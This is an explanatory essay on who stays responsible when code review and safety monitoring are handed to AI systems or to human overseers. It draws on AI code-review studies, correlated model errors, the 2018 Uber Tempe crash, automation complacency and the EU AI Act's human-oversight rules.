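*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. He measured productivity by the number of pull requests per engineer that were merged into the product. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

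Developers started using AI tools at different times, so the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting. To account for trends that affected everyone, they also looked at colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself increased output by a factor of about 1.46. They are more confident that AI increased output than they are about the size of the increase, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

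The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. These figures come from this study, and IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reported them, crediting researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

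Applying these shares to the growth in volume suggests that the company's engineers reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but roughly nine times as many had no human reviewer. Human reviews also included comments less often. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

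The effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. Developers who had merged AI-written changes were busier afterwards, but they did not do disproportionately more bug fixing.

He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower damage. Their measures miss outages, faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that has become hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which put no limit on what its engineers could spend on AI tools. Its records show that most changes were checked, but not how many faults the checks missed. If the company's duty was to make sure that changes were checked well, these records don't show whether it fulfilled that duty.

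Human review of public code is more uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public AI repositories of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. For "fleet operators", the heaviest users of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

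### What engineers report

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, November 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, which serves engineering managers, published the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. In the survey, 45% called review capacity their biggest bottleneck, but this finding calls for some caution because CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe they cannot keep up with reviewing.

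Other answers are less convenient for the sponsor. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. A change may get both kinds of review, but a developer who clicks "approve" without reading much may count that as a manual review. In addition, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail.

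Respondents to the survey were also asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of these respondents, 48% thought it was the person who requested the change, and 14% thought it was the person who approved it. Perhaps no person has read the code in this arrangement. The person who requested the change knows what it was for, but may not know whether it works.

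### Can a model take on a duty?

Both of those answers name a person. If the reviewing model could take on the duty itself, there would be another candidate.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that a person cannot pass responsibility to a program by giving it a task. When one person delegates a function to another, he writes, the second normally accepts it and gains both the power to do it and the responsibility for doing it. If the first person forces the second to do the task, this responsibility does not pass, because the second never agreed. A program cannot refuse to be started, so starting one is a "unilateral act", which Calderonio thinks is better described as activation than delegation. In his view, whatever the program does next, however inventive, carries out the instruction of the person who started it.

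Calderonio has an answer to the objection that AI models do refuse some requests. He considers a program with a rule that lets it disregard instructions at random, and argues that its refusals express the will of the programmer who added the rule. He could say the same about agents that appear to agree to a job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes markets where AI agents bid for tasks and negotiate the terms before committing themselves. An agent that bids when it could have declined seems very much to have accepted the task. Whether it really accepted depends on whether it has a will of its own, and more elaborate bidding would not settle that.

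People have many duties they never accepted. Someone whose quarrying causes a landslide owes the victims repair whether or not she agreed to it, and most people think a man whose contraception failed owes something to his child. So a model could have duties without having accepted them. At most, the lack of acceptance shows that a model cannot acquire a duty by agreement, as a hired firm can.

This reply removes an obstacle to thinking that models have duties, but gives no reason to think that they do. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, offer a reason to think that models cannot be accountable. They discuss government offices, where superiors hold officials to account through rewards and penalties. This works because people care about their jobs, their income and staying out of prison. Schmitz and Bryson regard AI systems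 as artefacts that do not share these concerns, and want humans to be held accountable by other humans.

This seems too strict as a test of who has duties, since a person indifferent to punishment still ought not to steal. It is more convincing as advice about whom to rely on. A company can retrain or replace a model that misses faults, which may improve the next review. But the company cannot rely on fear of losing the work to make the model check carefully, as it might with a contractor.

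Even if a model could owe the customers a careful review, it would only be a second party with a duty to them, and the company would owe them as much as before. If the model stopped working, the company would still have to find another reviewer, so by the test from the newsletter example it has only delegated. The customers haven't released the company from its duty either.

Calderonio concludes that responsibility stays with whoever presses the start button. In a software company, it may be hard to say who that is. An engineer opens a pull request, which starts a reviewing model that a manager installed and an administrator configured. The engineer triggered this review, but only the manager could have chosen a better model. If a fault got through because the model was a poor choice, the manager is more responsible than the engineer.

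### Chains of agents

An AI agent can also pass work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose rules for such chains. Suppose agent A asks agent B to build a payment page, and B asks agent C to write part of it. Under their proposal, B must check C's work and send A a signed statement about it. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C properly, but doesn't monitor C directly. To assess B's checking, A might require a trusted third party to certify B's methods.

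If C's mistake causes A a loss, A claims from B under their agreement, and B claims from C. Agents are accountable for everything they took on and "cannot absolve themselves of accountability by blaming subcontractors". Adams's building contractor and Essex, after the swimming lesson, were both in B's position.

In a long chain of delegation, the person who made the original request cannot reasonably audit every agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. They also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

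The paper does not test these proposals, and the systems they are meant for mostly do not exist yet. Accepting liability means little unless the agent can pay. The paper suggests that agents put up money before they start, but each firebreak then needs a person or company to supply that money. The customers who use the payment page also have no contract with A, B or C. Like the library in Brandt's example, they can ignore what the parties agreed among themselves and hold the company that sold them the software responsible.

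B's signature also proves only that B made the statement, not that C's work is sound. If B and C run on the same model, B may overlook the mistakes C is inclined to make. Tomašev and colleagues list dependence on a small number of models among the risks of their system, and research on model errors suggests they are right to do so.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

A company may hand review to a better-placed agent, as the earthquake case suggested. A model is better placed only if it catches more faults than the reviewer it replaces; being faster is not enough. If it works alongside another reviewer, it also matters whether it catches faults the other misses.

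*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to fail in similar ways. According to the summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the study covered more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more similar among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. A company that upgrades both its coding and reviewing models may therefore get fewer errors, but the two models may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

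*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that agreement among several models grading another model's work can look like stronger evidence than it is, because the models may share a mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of model judge. Its data could not show why, but shared training and unclear grading rules are possible explanations.

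Choosing an answer and finding a bug are different tasks, so these results are only indirect evidence about code review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, so nearly half of the distinct problems they reported appeared in only one review. Running the same reviewer twice can therefore be useful, although some of the extra findings may be false alarms.

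*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested whether it helps to have a different company's model review code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs, and each reviewed its own and the other's. A review could fix a program that had failed its tests, or break one that had passed.

| Writer | Reviewer | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 |
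| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 |

When reviewing code, Codex improved its own programs but made Claude's worse. Claude was the stronger writer, so its programs gave a reviewer fewer failures to fix and more working code to break. An analyst whom Kerner interviewed would not let the agent that wrote the code be its final reviewer. This is sensible if a good alternative is available, but the experiment suggests that a different reviewer can also do harm. The sample was small, and the direct comparison between the two mixed pairings was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

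### Do models favour their own work?

A model might also review code too leniently because it wrote it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) warned that models' preference for themselves could systematically influence what they do. Later work has found much less of it. When a model is unsure which of two answers is better, it may pick its own wrong answer by chance, which will look like bias in a careless experiment. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and found that such uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they had measured. With that uncertainty accounted for, half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

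*Style, Not Self* (2026) looked at code. Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, preferred its own solutions to those of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, 75.2% of the time. But DeepSeek, judging the same problems, also preferred Claude's solutions 64.2% of the time. Much of the remaining difference came from a preference for documentation. When only one solution included a written explanation of what the code does, Claude chose it 84% of the time. Once the researchers made the style of the solutions uniform, no model showed a significant preference for its own.

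*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) similarly found that models prefer text written by models, but found no detectable extra preference for their own. A company therefore has little reason to fear that a model will favor its own code when reviewing it. The greater risk is that any model will overrate tidy, well-explained code, and switching to another company's model would not remove that risk.

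### Counting what the reviewer missed

MASAI, a breast-screening trial in Sweden, tracked problems that emerged after a clear result, which the software industry mostly does not do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how the trial randomly assigned women to either standard screening, with two readings of each scan, or screening with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, so a human still read every scan. Researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, and which include those that screening missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them with AI support. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was no worse, and the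 reduction was not statistically significant. With AI support, the share of cancers that screening caught was 6.7 percentage points higher, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower. These results support using the software to help radiologists, but they do not show that it could replace them.

### A thousand changes

A company needs to know about the faults its reviewers miss, but it may struggle to find out about them. In an invented example, an engineering manager is responsible for reviewing 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. A human reviewer would miss 20 of the faults and a model would miss 10. Neither would raise false alarms. If the manager can use only one, the model is the better choice.

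If the manager uses both reviewers, the result depends on whether they miss the same faults. The human misses 40% of faults overall. If their misses are independent, the human also misses 40% of the ten faults the model misses, and four get through. If the human misses everything the model misses, all ten get through and the human review adds nothing. The two miss rates are the same in both cases, so the manager has to look at which faults each reviewer missed.

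Now suppose she uses the model alone. It rejects 40 faulty changes and approves 950 good ones and ten faulty ones. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. That is a good way to catch false alarms, but here the human would read the 40 changes the model correctly rejected and none of the ten faulty ones it approved.

The manager would do better to audit the approvals. She has an expert who never makes a mistake read a random 5% of them, or 48 changes. Each faulty change has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all ten stay out is about 0.95^10, or 60%. The audit will probably find nothing, even though the model misses one fault in five. Even if the model missed 20 faults, as many as the human, the audit would find nothing about 36% of the time.

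Repeating the audit helps. If the same thing happens with six batches of 1,000 changes, the chance of six clean audits is only about 5%. She could also plant 50 known faults among the changes and count how many the model misses, as the benefits official might do with her letters. A model that misses one fault in five would almost certainly miss several. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so faults that have reached customers would make a better test. But only 22% of the LeadDev respondents said their organisations track these.

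An audit also gives customers only limited protection. On average, this one finds half a fault and leaves nine and a half in the product. If the manager's duty is to arrange competently for a check, the audit is part of fulfilling it. If she must ensure that someone checks every change well, the audit can show that she has failed but can't replace the missing checks.

### When to stop checking the checkers

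The manager had a duty to check the changes. When she gave that work to a model, she was left with a duty to check the model. If she has a second model do the audit, she must find out whether that one audits well, and the same is true of anyone or anything she appoints to check it. Delegating a duty to check therefore always leaves her with another. Goodin lets a responsible person rely on a chain of checkers if she has some reason to trust it, but that reason can't always be another checker.

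Each new layer of review takes less work, but it also reveals less about the layer below. The first reviewer reads 1,000 changes, and the auditor reads 48 of the 960 it approves. Someone who audited 5% of the auditor's work would read two or three changes and learn almost nothing from them. Shared errors make this worse, because an auditor who misses everything the model misses could read all 960 approved changes and still find no faults.

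According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. If one model did most of that reviewing, those rounds were worth much less than fifty independent checks. The Claude Code team also claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. If so, nobody there could vouch for all of it as a lawyer vouches for a filing, though someone could still vouch for how the team checks it.

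The regress can stop at evidence that does not depend on another reviewer's judgement, such as a test that runs the payment page and compares the amount charged with the correct amount. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without some fixed standard, AI review is unreliable whether it approves or rejects code. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents keep dividing a task until tests or proofs can verify each part.

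Someone or something has to write the tests, however, and *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites research in which model-written tests reflected the errors of the model that wrote them. If a model wrongly treats refunds as taxable, its code may tax them and its tests may expect the tax. Somebody who knows what customers are owed has to decide what counts as correct. This is a natural role for a person, because she is no longer checking another checker. She can be wrong too, but customers will complain about a wrong refund, and their complaints are also evidence from outside the chain.

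Tests do not cover everything, so the manager must also decide how much more checking is worthwhile. If a careful human review takes 15 minutes, reading all 960 approved changes would take 240 hours. This would catch six of the ten remaining faults, or one every 40 hours, if the human's misses were independent of the model's. It would catch none if the human missed all the same faults as the model. Spending 40 hours per fault would be excessive for the colour of a button, but perhaps too little for code that controls who can see medical records.

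Some companies already sort changes this way. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes automated checks and AI reviews on several levels, with human approval that depends on the risk. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. If a change affects payments, access rules or databases, he would send it to an engineer who owns that part of the program. He has a product to sell, but it makes sense to focus scarce human attention where a missed fault would do most harm. The rule works only if someone can recognise a risky change, and 68% of the LeadDev respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

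The manager can therefore reasonably stop adding checkers when she has outside evidence of how often the last one fails, and when another check would prevent too little harm to justify adding it. She does not need to be certain that no fault remains, since she could not have been certain even if she had read every change herself. But her evidence is about a particular model reviewing a particular kind of code, so if the supplier replaces the model, she has to test the new one.

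## The safety driver set to watch a self-driving car

A company can usually fix a payment page after a customer reports a fault that the reviewing model missed, but a person watching a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to act. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Uber had put one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to watch it and take over if necessary. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to a crime, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

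### What Uber asked its driver to do

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates transport accidents to prevent future ones, and does not assign fault. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber told its safety drivers to watch the road and the driving system, and to take control in an emergency. They had to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake, and report unusual events on a dashboard tablet. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and had travelled the route 73 times with the car driving itself. She could take control at any moment by braking or steering.

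Uber banned drivers from using their phones. Records from a streaming service show that a television programme was playing on Vasquez's account for the whole trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last look down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five.

The driving system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it did not use its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to then hold off braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve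 violently. The driver was supposed to act during that second, but the system did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

An earlier alert might not have saved Herzberg, since the car needed about two seconds of maximum braking to stop. But Uber expected its drivers to notice hazards for themselves. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez therefore had a real chance to prevent Herzberg's death.

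### What the company had removed or left out

| Safeguard | What Uber did | What the NTSB concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own automatic braking | Switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving | This removed a layer of protection that Uber did not fully replace |
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Delayed it, and allowed it only if it could prevent a collision entirely | This made testing on public roads riskier |
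| A second person in the car | Stopped using one about five months before the crash | The driver had more to do, and nobody else was there to notice a hazard |
| Checks on drivers | Filmed them, but rarely watched the recordings | Oversight of the drivers was ineffective |
| Safety management | Had no safety division or company safety plan | An inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash |

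Uber had reasons for some of these decisions. The car was a modified Volvo, and both companies thought Uber's and Volvo's radars might interfere with each other. The brakes also weren't designed to resolve conflicting commands. But Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. These simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so they may be too optimistic. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved the interference problem, partly by changing the frequency of Uber's radars.

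The second person had mainly taken notes on what the car did. Uber decided that the tablet made note-taking easy enough for the driver to do alone, which also let the company put more cars on the road. The NTSB thought a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. Lockhart made a similar argument for keeping two engineers at Boulding. However, Uber's note-taker had a different job from the driver and would not always have been watching the road.

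Uber's own records weaken any defence that, having banned phones, it was entitled to expect adults to follow a simple safety rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers breaking the phone rule; it dismissed nine and retrained nine. It found that many even though it seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, so it had good reason to suspect that other drivers were doing the same. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched a recording of Vasquez before the crash, and the company had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

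The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their inattention, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign fault, so the distinction between probable cause and contributing factors does not mean that Vasquez was more to blame than Uber.

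### Why people stop watching

The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Drivers stay alert when a system fails every few minutes, but if it fails only once in several months, they have little reason on any given drive to think that watching the road will make a difference. Improving a system can therefore make its remaining failures harder for people to catch.

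Automation bias is a closely related tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends or reports. A radiologist shows this bias if she accepts a wrong diagnosis because the software suggested it, or overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it. In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

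These findings make Vasquez's inattention easier to understand, but they don't fully excuse it. Losing concentration is different from starting a television programme before a drive and leaving it on. The NTSB called one of her long looks away from the road deliberate. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, thought managers had become complacent too, because they had removed the second person while the tests seemed to be going well. They had less excuse than she did, since they could consider the risk in an office, without having to monitor a car moving at 40 miles per hour.

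### How the law treated the driver and the company

Prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they asked the attorney for Yavapai County, Sheila Polk, to decide on charges. Polk (2019) concluded in a March letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. She returned the case to Maricopa County for further review and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona.

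Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Reuters (Shepardson). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, and her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee (Newsday, 2023).

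Her lawyers also said that she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, which the tablet's records contradict. Because she pleaded guilty, the later account was never tested at trial. The prosecutor's description of the job was not quite accurate, since Uber had also made Vasquez responsible for the notes that a second person used to take, though she was not taking notes just before the crash.

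The difference between the two outcomes does not show that Uber met its duty. Polk had to decide whether the evidence supported a criminal charge, and a company can neglect a duty without committing a crime. A civil claim would have raised other issues, since American employers, like English ones, are usually liable for their employees' carelessness at work. Because of the settlement, no court had to decide how much of the responsibility was Uber's own.

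### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish's 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* describes accidents in which people blame a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

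One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but it appeared closed on the control panel because the indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Blaming the operators for misreading the situation leaves out the people who designed the panel.

Vasquez fits this description only in part. She had a clear view of the road and working brakes, and she knew she was not supposed to look at her phone. In the last few seconds she had more control over what happened than anyone else. But she did not control the arrangements that made a lapse so dangerous, such as the disabled automatic braking system and the empty passenger seat. So she can deserve blame for what she did and also be taking blame that belongs to Uber.

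An organisation may benefit from having someone else to blame even if it never planned to. In an article about his book *Why Delegate?*, Neil Mitchell argues that leaders often delegate partly so that someone else will take the blame. When investigators discovered that Volkswagen cars were cheating in emissions tests, the head of the company's American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible. Journalists later found that the engineers had sought approval from top management from the start. The NTSB does not suggest that Uber hired drivers to take the blame for crashes. Uber had practical reasons for employing them, but their presence in the cars also gave people someone obvious to accuse.

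### Two experiments on blame

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether delegation protects people from blame. In their laboratory game, the first of four players could choose a fair split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave 9 points each to the first and second players and 1 point each to the other two. The first player could also let the second player choose the split. One of the players who stood to lose could then pay to take points away from the others.

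When the first player chose the unfair split directly, the punishment fell mainly on that player. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, it fell mainly on the second, and the first was punished much less. The possibility of punishment also made people more likely to delegate. The second player gained just as much from the unfair split, so the first could easily guess that the second might choose it. But the second player was free to choose the fair split, so it was reasonable to punish that player. The experiment therefore shows that delegation can shift blame, but it doesn't show that people will blame someone who had little control.

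In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked how responsible overseers feel when an AI system limits their choices. They analysed the answers of 274 people, each of whom watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone got into difficulty, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do. Everyone saw six possible actions, but depending on their group, the AI system let them select all six, four, two or only one. A correct action was always available in the first nine videos, but every action in the tenth led to a crash.

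Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. People who had only one action available felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Faas and colleagues report a test statistic (a Kruskal-Wallis H of 98.87, with p below .001) but no standardised effect size. One can estimate the effect by dividing H by one less than the number of participants:

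98.87 / 273 ≈ 0.36

On this estimate, the number of available actions accounts for about 36% of the variation in the ranked answers, a large effect. By the same calculation, it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings of the AI system's responsibility. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups.

The effect may be large partly because some participants with more choice were thinking of crashes they really had caused when the final questionnaire asked about "the crash". They made more mistakes in the first nine rounds than participants with one action available, who could hardly go wrong. The setting was also artificial, because nobody was in danger and most participants probably had little experience with drones.

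### Blame is not the same as responsibility

Public blame does not seem to determine who is responsible. If it did, a company could reduce its responsibility by directing public anger at someone else, and Uber would owe Herzberg's family less of an explanation because the news reports were about Vasquez. But Uber had made the same decisions about brakes and staffing whether or not anyone heard about them.

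People's feelings about their own responsibility can be wrong too. In the tenth round of the drone study, nothing participants could do would have prevented the crash, so anyone who thought a better choice would have saved the drone was mistaken. Participants also attributed some responsibility to the AI system. Faas and colleagues take this to mean that people treated it as a moral agent, though under most philosophical theories it isn't one. But participants may only have meant that the system helped cause the crash, as when people say that ice was responsible for a fall.

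Still, judgements about blame are some evidence. Most readers of Brandt's library example blame Mary for refusing to pay, with good reason, because the library never agreed to her arrangement with John. The people who punished the second player in Bartling and Fischbacher's game also had a reason, because that player had made the final choice. But that choice does not by itself excuse the first player.

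### When appointing a reviewer is enough

Pedestrians in Tempe had not agreed to take part in Uber's tests, so hiring Vasquez to watch the car could not end the company's responsibility to them. At a minimum, Uber had to give its drivers the power to step in and a job that an ordinary person could do properly for a whole shift. It gave them that power but did too little to help them stay attentive.

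Uber also had to find out whether its safety drivers were watching. If a driver had stopped looking at the road on her first day alone, the camera would have recorded it, but her supervisors would probably not have known until a colleague reported her or the car hit something. In Goodin's terms, Uber could not be satisfied that a process was at work. This would have been true even if Herzberg had stayed at home that evening, because the failure was in the arrangement as well as in its result.

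Uber therefore seems to have failed in even the least demanding duty of oversight. If it had to ensure that someone watched the road well, its failure was even clearer. Vasquez's failure does not reduce Uber's. If two lifeguards are both reading while a child gets into trouble, neither is excused by the other's inattention. A court may divide the damages between them, as one did after the swimming lesson in Basildon, but each still had a duty to watch the pool.

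A company has done more than supply someone to blame if its reviewer makes harm substantially less likely and it would notice if she stopped doing so. It doesn't have to guarantee that she never makes a mistake. Suppose Uber had kept the second person and Volvo's braking, and had regularly checked that its drivers were attentive. If a driver had then looked away once, just before a crash, Uber would still have had to explain the crash and compensate the family, but it would have had a much stronger case that it had arranged the oversight competently.

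### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to rank job applicants. It largely leaves cars to separate legislation, so its oversight rules would not have governed Uber's tests even in Europe. But they do provide a legal answer to what an organisation owes when it appoints a human overseer.

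Article 14 concerns how the *provider*, normally the company that develops the system, must design it. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to:

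- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 concerns the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. (Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider.)

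Neither article imposes a separate legal duty on the individual overseer. They describe what she must be able to do and require the provider and the deployer to make it possible. A recruiter who oversees a ranking tool should therefore have time to read applications and permission to reject the tool's ranking. If her manager expects her to approve 300 rankings an hour, she lacks the support that Article 26 requires, whatever her training and job title. The deployer delegates the checking but keeps duties of its own. This arrangement is close to Goodin's account of supervision.

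When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, the Act normally bars anyone from acting on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some policing and border uses are exempt.

The EU originally planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026 to the first group of high-risk systems, which includes those used in recruitment and education. A 2026 amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

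### Can anyone do the job?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, criticises laws like this in his 2022 paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring this oversight anyway can make a faulty system look safe, and it lets governments and suppliers avoid responsibility for the system's mistakes. The NTSB similarly wrote of monitoring that "humans are very poor at this task".

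If Green is right, Article 14's requirement about automation bias looks weak. An overseer can know that people rely on machines too much and still do it. Parasuraman and Manzey's findings give little reason to think that a warning in the instructions will be enough. It also seems unfair to make a person responsible for noticing rare failures when the organisation has evidence that people in her position usually miss them.

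Defenders of human oversight can reply that people's performance depends on how the organisation designs the job. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's braking system on and tested at no more than 25 miles per hour. The NTSB thought the second person and the monitoring had begun to correct the earlier weaknesses, though it did not measure how many hazards the new teams missed.

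The drone study is less encouraging. Restricting people's choices improved their decisions only when they had a single action left, which gave them little to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer in such cases. They also warn designers against giving overseers "pseudo-choices", which look like control but can't prevent the harm. But their participants had only a few seconds to act. A recruiter who can spend ten minutes on an application, or ask the applicant for more information, has a better chance of catching a mistake.

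Green's argument is therefore most convincing when the job is to watch a reliable system for hours and react at once, and less so when a person has time to examine individual decisions. He proposes that government agencies should have to produce evidence that people can do the oversight before relying on it. A deployer could get some of this evidence by adding applications with known errors to the recruiter's pile, just as the engineering manager could plant faults in code. Articles 14 and 26 do not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, but it is hard to see how an employer could know that its recruiter is competent without such a test. If she misses most of the errors even with enough time and training, the employer should redesign the job, set rules in advance for what the tool may do, or stop using it.

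## A researcher whose AI agent handles her correspondence

A recruiter who oversees a ranking tool can stop at one application and read it properly. Someone overseeing an AI agent will find it harder to pick such a moment, because the agent carries out many steps towards a goal without asking permission for each. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) ask in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* how a person can oversee such an agent, and what that person owes when it causes harm.

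In the main example, the head of a research group has an agent manage her professional correspondence with collaborators, students, journalists and administrators. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on anything that needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour.

### Why she cannot check every message or wait for the totals

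If the researcher approves each action, the agent stops saving her time. If it handles 40 items an hour and she needs a minute for each, she would spend 40 minutes of every hour approving them. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "synchronic overload" for situations like this, in which the speed and scale of AI exceed what people can oversee at that moment.

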